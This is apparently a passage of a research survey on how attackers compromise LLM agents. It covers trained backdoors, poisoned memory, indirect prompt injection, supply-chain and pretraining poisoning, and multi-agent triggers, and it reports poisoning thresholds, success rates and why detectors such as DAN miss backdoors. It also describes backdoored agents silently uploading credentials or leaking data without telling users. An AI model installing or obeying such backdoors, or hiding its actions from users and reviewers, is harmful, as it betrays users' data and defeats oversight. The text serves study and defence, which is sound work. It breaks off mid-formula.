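# How attackers take control of individual LLM agents through backdoors, poisoned memory and hijacked communication

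## How LLM agents work together, and what it means to control one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one small unit, or token, at a time. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, in which it reads an input, plans, calls a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, reads the result and plans again. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages as they work on a shared task. Agents often read text written by strangers and act with the permissions of the people they work for, so an attacker who influences one agent may also be able to use those permissions. Researchers have studied three main ways to gain that influence: training a hidden behaviour into an agent's model, corrupting the memory it consults, and tampering with the messages it receives.

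### One task in a system of four agents

A small system will serve as the running example. An orchestrator splits each task, assigns the parts and combines the answers. A research agent reads the web, a coding agent writes programs and runs them, and a reviewer checks the result before the user sees it.

In *Magentic-One* (2024), an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and operate a terminal. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory, creates subagents to search the web in parallel and merges their findings. Such designs are attractive for their performance. On Anthropic's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Both designs are centralised. *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes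 decentralised systems, where agents debate or vote, and hybrids of the two. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others, and it affects how far a compromise spreads.

Suppose someone in an accounts department asks for a script that reads a folder of PDF invoices and adds up the totals. The orchestrator asks the research agent which software library suits the job. The research agent runs a search, opens a few pages and replies with a recommendation. The orchestrator forwards it to the coding agent, which installs the library, writes the script and tries it on a sample. The reviewer reads the code, and the orchestrator delivers the script to the user.

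Inside each agent the same cycle repeats. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between thoughts, which are passages of reasoning that change nothing outside the model, and actions, which bring back an observation. The research agent's thought might be that it needs a comparison of PDF libraries; the action is then a search and the observation is the list of results. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, give the cycle a compact notation:

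$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the observation the environment $O$ returns. The model $\pi_\theta$ is treated as a probability distribution over possible next steps, and $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers learned in training. The agent draws each step from that distribution, given the request and everything that has happened so far. Its last step, $ta_N$, contains the answer. Because $o_{<i}$ includes every earlier observation, a corrupted web page the agent reads at step 2 is still among its inputs at step 10.

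The same symbols describe messages between agents. The orchestrator's instruction is the coding agent's $q$, and the research agent's $ta_N$ reaches the orchestrator as an observation. The orchestrator sees the recommendation but not the pages it is based on. This compression is a large part of why people use subagents, but it leaves the orchestrator with little to check the recommendation against.

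When the task ends, this working context disappears. Long-term memory is what survives: records that an agent stores after one session and retrieves in later ones. If the same user returns a month later wanting a script for receipts, the system converts the new request into an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text so that similar texts lie close together. It then compares that list with the embeddings of the stored records. A common yardstick is cosine similarity,

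$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The three agents that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked retrieved the three, four and five most similar records respectively, and placed them before the new request as worked examples. Nothing in the calculation reflects who wrote a record or whether it is true.

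Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describe reading and writing with two operations. With $q_t$ for the request in session $t$, they are:

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},q_t), \qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

Before the session, the retrieval method $\rho$ selects context $c_t$ from memory $M_{t-1}$, and the system adds it to the request. After the session, an update $U$ incorporates the full session record $\tau_t$ into memory, producing $M_t$. The update may extract facts, merge entries or link them. Since $\tau_t$ includes the observations, text from a stranger's web page can end up in $M_t$.

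### Where an attacker can enter

In this notation, an attacker can change the weights $\theta$, the memory $M$, or the messages that arrive as $q$ or $o$. For each, it helps to ask what access the attacker needs, how long the influence lasts and what activates it.

| Entry point | Access needed | Duration | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A hand in the training data, the training run or the distribution of the model | As long as the agent uses those weights | A trigger: a word, phrase or situation fixed during training |
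| Long-term memory | Write access to the store or, in weaker versions, only the ability to send requests or publish text the agent will read | Across sessions, until someone removes the record | A later request similar enough to retrieve the record |
| Messages | A position between two agents, control of a sender, or text that a sender will pass on | Usually the current task, unless an agent stores the message | The receiving agent reads the message |

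*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they enter at planning, memory or tool use, and rates seven of them for access and persistence. It classes three memory attacks as long-term but BadAgent, which fine-tunes the model, as short-term. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the short-term label is odd unless persistence refers to a single triggered run. In the paper's experiments with a GPT-based model, which do concern what happens within a run, triggers persisted in 43.58% of planning attacks, 60.28% of attacks through tools and 77.97% of attacks through memory.

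### Full control, conditional control and influence

An attacker fully controls an agent when they decide everything it sends and does, for example by operating the server it runs on. The other agents may not notice, because its messages still arrive in the usual format from the usual sender.

Conditional control is narrower and harder to spot. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. Otherwise, the agent works normally. The coding agent in the example could write sound scripts for months and add a hidden upload only to scripts that handle invoices. The attacker does not have to be present when this happens. Yang, Bi and colleagues point out that the trigger can be an ordinary phrase, so unsuspecting users set it off.

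An attacker who influences an agent corrupts what it reads without changing its model or standing instructions. Engineers still call the agent honest because it runs as its operator built it, but it is misled. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an email that misrepresents a user's preference and asks for outgoing invoices to be sent to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

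All three count as compromise here because an attacker is steering the result. A faulty agent gives wrong answers, whatever the cause, and most faults need no attacker. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of the failed runs they examined from their 2022 agent on a question-answering test to reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple queries and selected search-optimised content farms over academic PDFs.

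The content farms show how a faulty agent can become a compromised one. If an agent trusts whatever ranks highly, somebody can mislead it by writing a page for it to find. But a compromised agent can still give correct answers. Yang, Bi and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes an agent always call one particular translation tool and still return a correct translation, so a reviewer that checks only final answers would miss it. An attacker's errors are also harder to outvote than ordinary ones, because they all favor the same result, while ordinary errors tend to differ. Distributed computing models both faulty and compromised agents as Byzantine agents, which may deviate from their instructions in any way, by fault or by malice.

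### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Attackers can influence an agent because its model may treat text as an instruction even when the operator never meant it as one. Exploiting this is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat. Until then, most work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

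This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance, so that the database engine can never interpret the form's contents as part of it. David C argues that language models have no such fix, because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text.

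Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such labels as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from that activity. Since the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with no tags at all. They still scored 85% when the researchers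 tagged the whole conversation as user text, so style affected the score more than the tags did. The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Better training might reduce that confusion, but there is an argument that it cannot provide a guarantee. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. Let $Z$ be the representation of a piece of text and $R$ its origin. If both origins are equally likely, even the best possible guess at $R$ from $Z$ has an error rate of

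$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_{Z\mid R=\text{trusted}},\,P_{Z\mid R=\text{untrusted}})\bigr),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart two distributions are and reaches 1 only when they do not overlap at all. Any overlap therefore means some error. At the input layer the overlap is certain, because the word "should" has the same embedding in an operator's instruction and in a stranger's web page. Deeper in the network, where context has altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it. The gardening experiment suggests that the assumption is a fair one for the models Ye and colleagues tested.

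The theorem rules out perfect prevention within the model but does not establish how rare failures can become. It also does not apply to designs that enforce a separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or a program outside the model that decides which tool calls may go ahead. David C gives similar practical advice, based on viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can persuade to act on its behalf. In the example, the coding agent is the deputy, and fixed limits on what it may install or send would hold even if an injection succeeded.

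An attacker can use more than one of the entry points with a single injected page. The research agent reads the page, its recommendation carries the effect to the coding agent, and the memory update may keep it for next month. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies such chains by the first boundary that fails, here the one between the system and its environment, and treats the rest of the chain as propagation.

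### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wants. For attacks on memory, researchers also report an injection success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's content gets into storage, whether or not an agent later acts on it. The two rates can differ widely. Dong and colleagues' attack averaged 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success. Against an agent that answers questions about hospital records in the MIMIC-III dataset, the rates were 95.6% and 57.0%.

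Papers do not use these terms consistently, so a percentage means little without its definition. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) defines "attack success rate" as the rate at which malicious instructions reach memory, or injection success. Its "retrieval success rate" is how often those stored instructions influence a later answer. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues use "retrieval success rate" for how often a poisoned record is retrieved from memory, and measure later behaviour separately.

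*MIND* (2026), a proposed defence, reports attack success separately for retrieval, for the agent's response to what it retrieved, and for the whole task. The whole-task figure counts every incorrect final answer as a success for the attacker, so it also includes mistakes the agent would have made without an attack.

An attack's overall success rate is the product of its success rates at each stage. If 90% of an attacker's records reach memory, later requests retrieve 60% of those and the agent acts on half of what it retrieves, the attack succeeds about 27% of the time. A defender who sees only the 27% cannot tell which stage is stopping attacks, so it helps to measure each stage separately.

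The attacker also needs the agent to keep doing its normal work well. An agent that starts failing is likely to be inspected or replaced, and a backdoor or planted record is useful only if the agent stays in service until the trigger appears. Researchers therefore report accuracy on clean tasks alongside attack success. Dong and colleagues found that performance on unrelated requests fell by less than 2% on three of their four datasets. On the fourth, a multiple-choice test, it fell by 10%, probably because the planted records had crowded out useful examples.

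Feng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a coding agent, with the attacker trying to hide destructive operations, such as deleting a database, behind code that looked correct. One attack, from *AgentPoison* (2024), plants records in memory and uses an optimised trigger to make the agent retrieve them. With GPT-4o mini as the model, it succeeded in 98.01% of triggered runs. The agent's accuracy at its actual task was 56.74% in those runs, compared with 58.95% with no attack. A developer watching only accuracy could easily mistake that difference for noise.

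## Backdoors trained into an agent's model

Developers often turn a general language model into an agent by fine-tuning it on records of completed tasks. Each record contains a request, the thoughts and actions used to handle it, and the resulting observations. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to take the recorded steps in similar situations. An attacker who supplies some of the records, or who fine-tunes the model and publishes it, can use the same process to install a backdoor.

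### How training binds a trigger to a behaviour

The attacker mixes clean records of tasks done properly with poisoned records that contain the trigger and show the agent doing what the attacker wants. A model can reproduce both kinds only if its behaviour depends on whether the trigger is present.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect. They generated about 9,000 conversations about software engineering and made two copies of each, one with a system date before 2026 and the other with a date in 2026 and one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials. Nothing else differed, so only the date could predict the extra command. The trained models ran the command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026.

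The models also did not mention the upload to the user, although training had not rewarded them for leaving it out. Both copies of each conversation ended with the same reply, which never mentioned the upload, and the models learned to reply that way. When the researchers showed a model without this training the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

Yang and colleagues had given the general form of the training objective in 2024, in the notation they use for the agent's cycle:

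$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q^*,\,ta^*)\sim D^*}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta\left(ta_i^*\mid q^*,\ ta_{<i}^*,\ o_{<i}^*\right)\right]$$

$D^*$ is the set of poisoned records, and an asterisk marks anything that belongs to a poisoned record. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, so each factor is the probability that the model takes the recorded step, given everything before it. Their product over all $N$ steps is the probability that the model follows the whole record. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the records, and $\max_\theta$ means that training searches for the weights that maximise this average. The attacker writes the thoughts and actions, while the observations come from the environment. The same training run also includes clean records, which train the model to behave normally in the same way.

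In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, Pallakonda and colleagues never managed to install the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. The balance between poisoned and clean examples determined whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the hidden command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models were that selective.

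### Three forms of agent backdoor

Because the objective is a product over steps, an attacker can alter any of the steps. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of poisoned record, which they call Query-Attack, Observation-Attack and Thought-Attack. A hat marks the parts that carry the trigger or the attacker's behaviour:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Query-Attack:}\quad & (\hat q,\ ta_1,\dots,ta_j,\ \hat{ta}_{j+1},\dots,\hat{ta}_N)\\
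\text{Observation-Attack:}\quad & (q,\ ta_1,\dots,ta_j,\ \hat{ta}_{j+1},\dots,\hat{ta}_N),\quad j\ge 1\\
\text{Thought-Attack:}\quad & (q,\ \hat{ta}_1,\dots,\hat{ta}_{N-1},\ ta_N)
\end{aligned}$$

In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. Someone asks a shopping agent for sneakers, and the agent adds "Adidas" to its first search and chooses only from the results. Here $j=0$, because the first step is already corrupt. The behaviour can also start later. For example, an agent asked to delete one file might list the directory as usual and then delete everything in it.

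In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in what the agent observes, not in the user's request. The shopping agent searches for sneakers normally, but if Adidas products appear in the results, it buys one of them even when another product suits the user better. The agent must take at least one step before it can observe anything, so $j$ cannot be zero.

A Thought-Attack changes the agent's intermediate steps but leaves the final answer $ta_N$ correct. For example, the agent mentioned earlier always calls one particular translation tool, so whoever runs that tool can read the text.

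A model that only answers questions goes straight from $q$ to an answer. It receives no observations in which an attacker could hide a trigger, and it takes no intermediate actions that could do harm while the answer stays correct. Some models write out their reasoning first, but that text has no effect outside the model until a program acts on it. An agent can do harm before it answers, for example by sending a document to the wrong translation tool.

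The first two forms differ in where the trigger sits, and the third differs from both in what it changes, so an attacker can combine it with either one. For example, a trigger in a web page could make the agent run a hidden tool call during a task that still ends with the right answer.

### The experiments of 2024

Yang and colleagues tested the first two forms on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned it on 1,866 records from six agent tasks, including 351 from a simulated web shop, plus up to 50 poisoned shopping records. To create the poisoned records, they gave GPT-4 the attacker's goal along with the normal instructions. They then tested each fine-tuned model on 100 requests for sneakers.

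| Poisoned records | Success, trigger in the request | Success, trigger in an observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7–9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The first row shows that a clean agent sometimes buys Adidas sneakers anyway, so about 8 of the 78 points in the last column can be explained without a backdoor.

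Performance on other tasks changed little. With 50 poisoned records, success on a household simulation fell from 86% to 82% for both forms of the attack. On database tasks, it fell from 28% to 23.7% with the trigger in the request and to 26% with the trigger in an observation. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the corrupted first step, which may affect how the agent begins other tasks. Scores for shopping requests unrelated to sneakers did not fall.

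On sneaker requests, the average score for how well the purchase matched the request dropped from 65 to 48 in the first form of the attack and from 64 to 40 in the second. The agents still completed about as many purchases as before, so a developer who counted only completed orders would not have noticed the drop.

The backdoors occasionally activated without their trigger. On 200 requests that did not mention sneakers, the models trained to respond to a trigger in the request bought Adidas products up to 1% of the time, always when the user had asked for shoes. When Yang and colleagues widened the trigger to include shirts, boots and other clothing, the attack's success rate fell to 68% with the trigger in the request and 61% with it in an observation. They suspect that the clean training records weakened the attack, since some contained the same words but ended with the purchase of another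 brand.

For the third form, they trained agents on about 4,000 tool-use records, 80 of them for translation, and varied how many of those 80 called the attacker's chosen tool. Agents trained on more of these calls used the tool more often, but still completed tasks at close to the rate of a clean agent.

Yang and colleagues also tried DAN, a detector that had worked well on text classifiers. It measures how far a model's internal activity is from what is normal for clean inputs. When set to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean samples, DAN missed at least 95% of the samples with a trigger in the request and all of those with a trigger in an observation. Even when the researchers specified which step to examine, it missed at least 82% of the request triggers and all of the observation triggers. A classifier gives one short output, whereas an agent produces many long thoughts, and the attacker's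 contribution may be a few words in one of them.

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) found similar weaknesses in other models. They backdoored three agent models of 6 to 13 billion parameters on three tasks, using at most 500 poisoned samples. In the operating-system task, a phrase in the user's command made the agent download and run a malicious program. In the other two tasks, the trigger was part of the environment, either an invisible button on a web page or a particular product in a shop. The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time in every combination, and no agent misbehaved without the trigger. However, half of the training data was poisoned by default. When the share was cut to 20%, success on the operating-system task fell to 35% under one fine-tuning method but stayed at 100% under another.

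### Why triggers in observations are harder to learn

A trigger may be no harder to learn when it comes late in the input. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) reports that in ordinary fine-tuning of the same Llama 2 model, triggers at the beginning, middle and end of a prompt worked about equally well, with success between 98% and 100% on three of four tasks.

A more likely explanation is that the agent has more to learn when the trigger is in an observation. When the trigger is in the request, the agent mainly has to learn to change one search, because the results are then mostly Adidas products and any normal choice among them serves the attacker. With the trigger in an observation, it has to search normally, pick out the brand from a long and varied list, and pass over better options. Clean records may also include lists where Adidas appears and the agent buys something else, which would train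 it not to favor the brand.

This fits the BadAgent results, where triggers in the environment succeeded at least 91% of the time in the main experiment. The trigger there was one specific button or product, and the training data contained far more examples of it. So the difficulty seems to depend on how distinctive the trigger is and how often it appears in the training data.

### Coding agents that reason before they act

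Agents in 2024 wrote their actions as text and worked on fairly short tasks. A coding agent in 2026 reasons at length, works through many steps and issues tool calls in a fixed format. A surrounding program, the harness, executes those calls, often with all the user's permissions.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) backdoored Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, two models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The trigger was a string that the agent would encounter in a file's name or contents. One version of the attack deleted the user's working files, which ended the task. Another leaked the user's later commands and a third opened the machine to remote access, and in both cases the agent then finished the task. For each poisoned training record, the researchers added a matching clean one without the trigger, so that the model would not learn to carry out the attack on tool results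 in general.

The attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on tasks like those in training. On unfamiliar code repositories, it succeeded 32.7% to 63.4% of the time with one poisoned record for every four clean ones, and 84.1% to 94.8% of the time with one for every two. Testing only on familiar tasks would have missed that difference.

The attack depended on reasoning passages in the poisoned records, in which the agent noted the trigger and decided to act on it. Without those passages, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Defenders who read the model's reasoning could therefore spot the attack before the agent carries it out, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

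This first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made both models worse at normal coding, so the researchers added a second stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each step used 8 tasks with 8 attempts at each, so the smaller model's 12 steps used only 768 attempts. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and attack success in unfamiliar repositories.

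| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before poisoning | 31.0 | 42.9 | n/a |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, before poisoning | 40.9 | 54.3 | n/a |
| 9B, after fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

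The smaller model scored higher than the original on one benchmark and close to it on the other. Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance, but for the larger model this is true only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded. Its scores barely changed when those runs were included, as a user would include them, since a coding agent that doesn't finish is no use.

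The backdoor survived in both cases, probably because the practice tasks did not contain the trigger, so the hidden behaviour never appeared and the scoring program had nothing to penalise. In SilentCall, Pallakonda and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the hidden command directly, but this did not make it more reliable than fine-tuning already had. In general, later training has less predictable effects. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from complete erasure to a backdoor that takes a different route.

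An attacker who publishes a model cannot know which harness people will run it in. Syros and colleagues prepared their poisoned records with Claude Code, where the 4B model's backdoor worked 97% of the time. It worked 74% of the time in a harness called Pi and 37.3% of the time in OpenAI's Codex, which formats commands differently. The researchers could also make the backdoor depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. Without that tool, the backdoor never worked, so a tester using another harness would not have found it.

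### How ordinary users set off a backdoor

In earlier language-model backdoors, the attacker typically entered the trigger, but with an agent backdoor the victim can do so unknowingly. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built triggers from one to five terms that are common in a given field, such as the names of streaming software. Anyone who asked a normal question containing those terms activated the backdoor. In SilentCall, the date alone is enough to activate it, whatever words the user chooses. In Kerkoporta, a developer might ask for a list of unfinished items in a project, and the agent finds the trigger while looking through the files.

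A trigger that is part of the user's request defeats one common defence, rephrasing the request before the agent sees it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, point out that if the trigger is "sneaker" and the user wants sneakers, no faithful rephrasing can remove it. Their alternative, ReAgent, checks whether each action fits the thought before it, then has the agent reconstruct the user's request from its thoughts and compares the result with the original. The first check catches attacks that corrupt only the actions, and the second may catch those that also corrupt the thoughts. In one database attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAgent cut the attack's success rate to 4%, while the other defences left it above 90%. It would probably be less effective against the translation example, where the agent's thoughts and actions all fit a request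 to translate something.

Another option is to inspect what the agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues screened every tool call with a small classifier and passed the most suspicious ones to a language model, which judged whether the user's request justified them. The system caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. But all the uploads were the same command, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different one.

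### A backdoored agent in a team

In a multi-agent system, the trigger can also come from another agent. Suppose the coding agent from the invoice example has a backdoor triggered by the name of a certain software library, which the user has never heard of. The research agent finds the library on a web page, the orchestrator passes the recommendation on, and the name activates the coding agent's backdoor. The research agent and the orchestrator both did their jobs properly. If the coding agent uploads files while testing its script, the reviewer will not find the upload in the finished code, and the coding agent's report may not mention it.

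Using the same model for several agents makes this worse. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that the agents all share any backdoor in the model, so a reviewer built on the coding agent's model is a poor check on that agent. Separately tuned specialists avoid that problem, but each one adds another model that could be compromised.

Testing agents one at a time may not reveal a backdoor either. In *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026) trained agents to open their messages with phrases that other poisoned agents recognise, and to misbehave only when they see such phrases from at least three peers. Eight agents discussed each question over three rounds and then voted. When three were poisoned, each saw the phrases from only two peers, and the group's accuracy on six tests stayed between 70% and 91%, about the same as for a group with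 no poisoned agents. When four were poisoned, they gave the attacker's answer at least 95% of the time and the group's accuracy fell to 1% or less. Four such phrases from a single sender had no effect.

The collapse in accuracy overstates the attacker's control, because it was easier to stop the group from answering correctly than to make it choose the attacker's answer. In the three tests where Xiao and colleagues checked this, the attacker's answer won the vote on 85% of commonsense questions and 65% of general-knowledge questions, but only 15% of maths problems, where most votes ended in a tie.

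Their proposed defence, LATTE, records how an agent's internal activity changes as it reads its peers' messages in normal discussions. If a later change looks unusual, LATTE withholds the agent's reply from the others, and it excludes the agent after two such changes in a row. This brought accuracy back to between 69% and 90%. In two tool-use tests, use of the attacker's tool fell from 75% to 14% in one but only from 34% to 25% in the other. LATTE also needs access to the model's internal activity, so it cannot protect agents whose models run behind another company's interface.

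## How backdoors enter the supply chain and whether they can be removed

Developers usually build an agent by taking a base model that another organisation has trained and fine-tuning it on records they have bought, downloaded or collected. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5. If a company builds the research agent from the invoice example this way, a backdoor could be planted by the base model's publisher, the people who wrote the model's training text, the suppliers of the fine-tuning records or the owners of the websites that appear in those records.

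*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested three routes by which a backdoor can enter an agent. In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the training records. In the second route, the attacker publishes a backdoored base model, which the developer fine-tunes on clean data. In environment poisoning, the attacker controls only a web page or tool that the developer's own agent comes across while collecting training records.

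### How many documents it takes to poison a base model

A base model learns from text on the public web, so an attacker can try to poison it by publishing text online. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, so poisoning a large model would take a very large number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of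 the training text.

Gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than a hidden tool call, and Souly and colleagues measured it before the later training that turns a base model into an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that their result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The poisoned documents looked like changelogs or forum answers and stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a certain command, which downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it.

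When these documents made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests that contained the trigger, a file path with a company's name in it. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations were much less effective, at 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string.

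By the paper's figures, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. If backdooring agent actions also takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents, that number is probably well above 250. But success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, so larger models may need fewer.

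An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate that a comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up there. At that rate, placing 250 documents would require comments on about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. Placing 500,000 documents would require comments on almost 400 million pages.

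### Poisoned training records

The records used for fine-tuning are a smaller target, and poisoning them takes far fewer examples. Boisvert and colleagues ran their experiments on two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service, where an agent uses tools to look up accounts and change orders, and WebArena-Lite consists of web-browsing tasks. They ran 115 of τ-Bench's retail tasks three times each and all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks twice. In both, the attacker aimed to make the agent send the user's details or goal to an outside server.

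The researchers began with about 4,000 clean samples for τ-Bench and 45,000 for WebArena, and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers looked harmless. One was a privacy notice in a customer's record, and the other was a passage about accessibility that a web page's code hid from human visitors.

On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate of only 1.0%, but 100 produced 97.1%. On WebArena, the backdoor first appeared at 225 samples and reached a 99.1% success rate at 454. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned samples for their date-triggered backdoor, so the threshold depends on the model, the task and the trigger. With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, a natural-language trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a string of random identifiers succeeded only 8.4% of the time.

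The table compares direct poisoning with environment poisoning, which the next part explains.

| Benchmark and model | Training | Poisoned share | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | None | n/a | 22.6% | n/a |
| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | Clean records | 0% | 41.7% | n/a |
| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | Poisoned records | 5% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | Poisoned environment | 5% | 43.8% | 100% |
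| WebArena, Qwen 2.5 7B | None | n/a | 0.6% | n/a |
| WebArena, Qwen 2.5 7B | Poisoned records | 25% | 17.0% | 100% |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | None | n/a | 0.6% | n/a |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned environment | 2.3% | 16.3% | 91.7% |

Boisvert and colleagues say the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones, but on τ-Bench, the model trained with 5% poisoned records scored about six points below the clean version. However, a developer who bought the records would have no clean version to compare it with, and would see only that the score rose from 22.6% to 35.4%.

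The attacker's goal also affects how easy the backdoor is to notice. When the web agent was backdoored to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but task success was only 5%. Leaking data is less noticeable because it takes one extra call, after which the agent can carry on with its work.

### How a poisoned environment misleads the teacher

Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a strong agent, the teacher, work through tasks unsupervised. They then fine-tune a cheaper model, the student, on the teacher's records. Environment poisoning exploits this arrangement.

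Suppose the teacher is browsing the web to produce training records for the research agent. The attacker owns one of the pages it visits and has hidden an instruction there. In the paper's notation, the page would normally give the teacher an observation $o$, but the attacker changes it to

$$o^{\dagger}=(o,\,t,\,j), \qquad \pi_\sigma(o^{\dagger})=a^{\dagger}\ \text{with high probability,}$$

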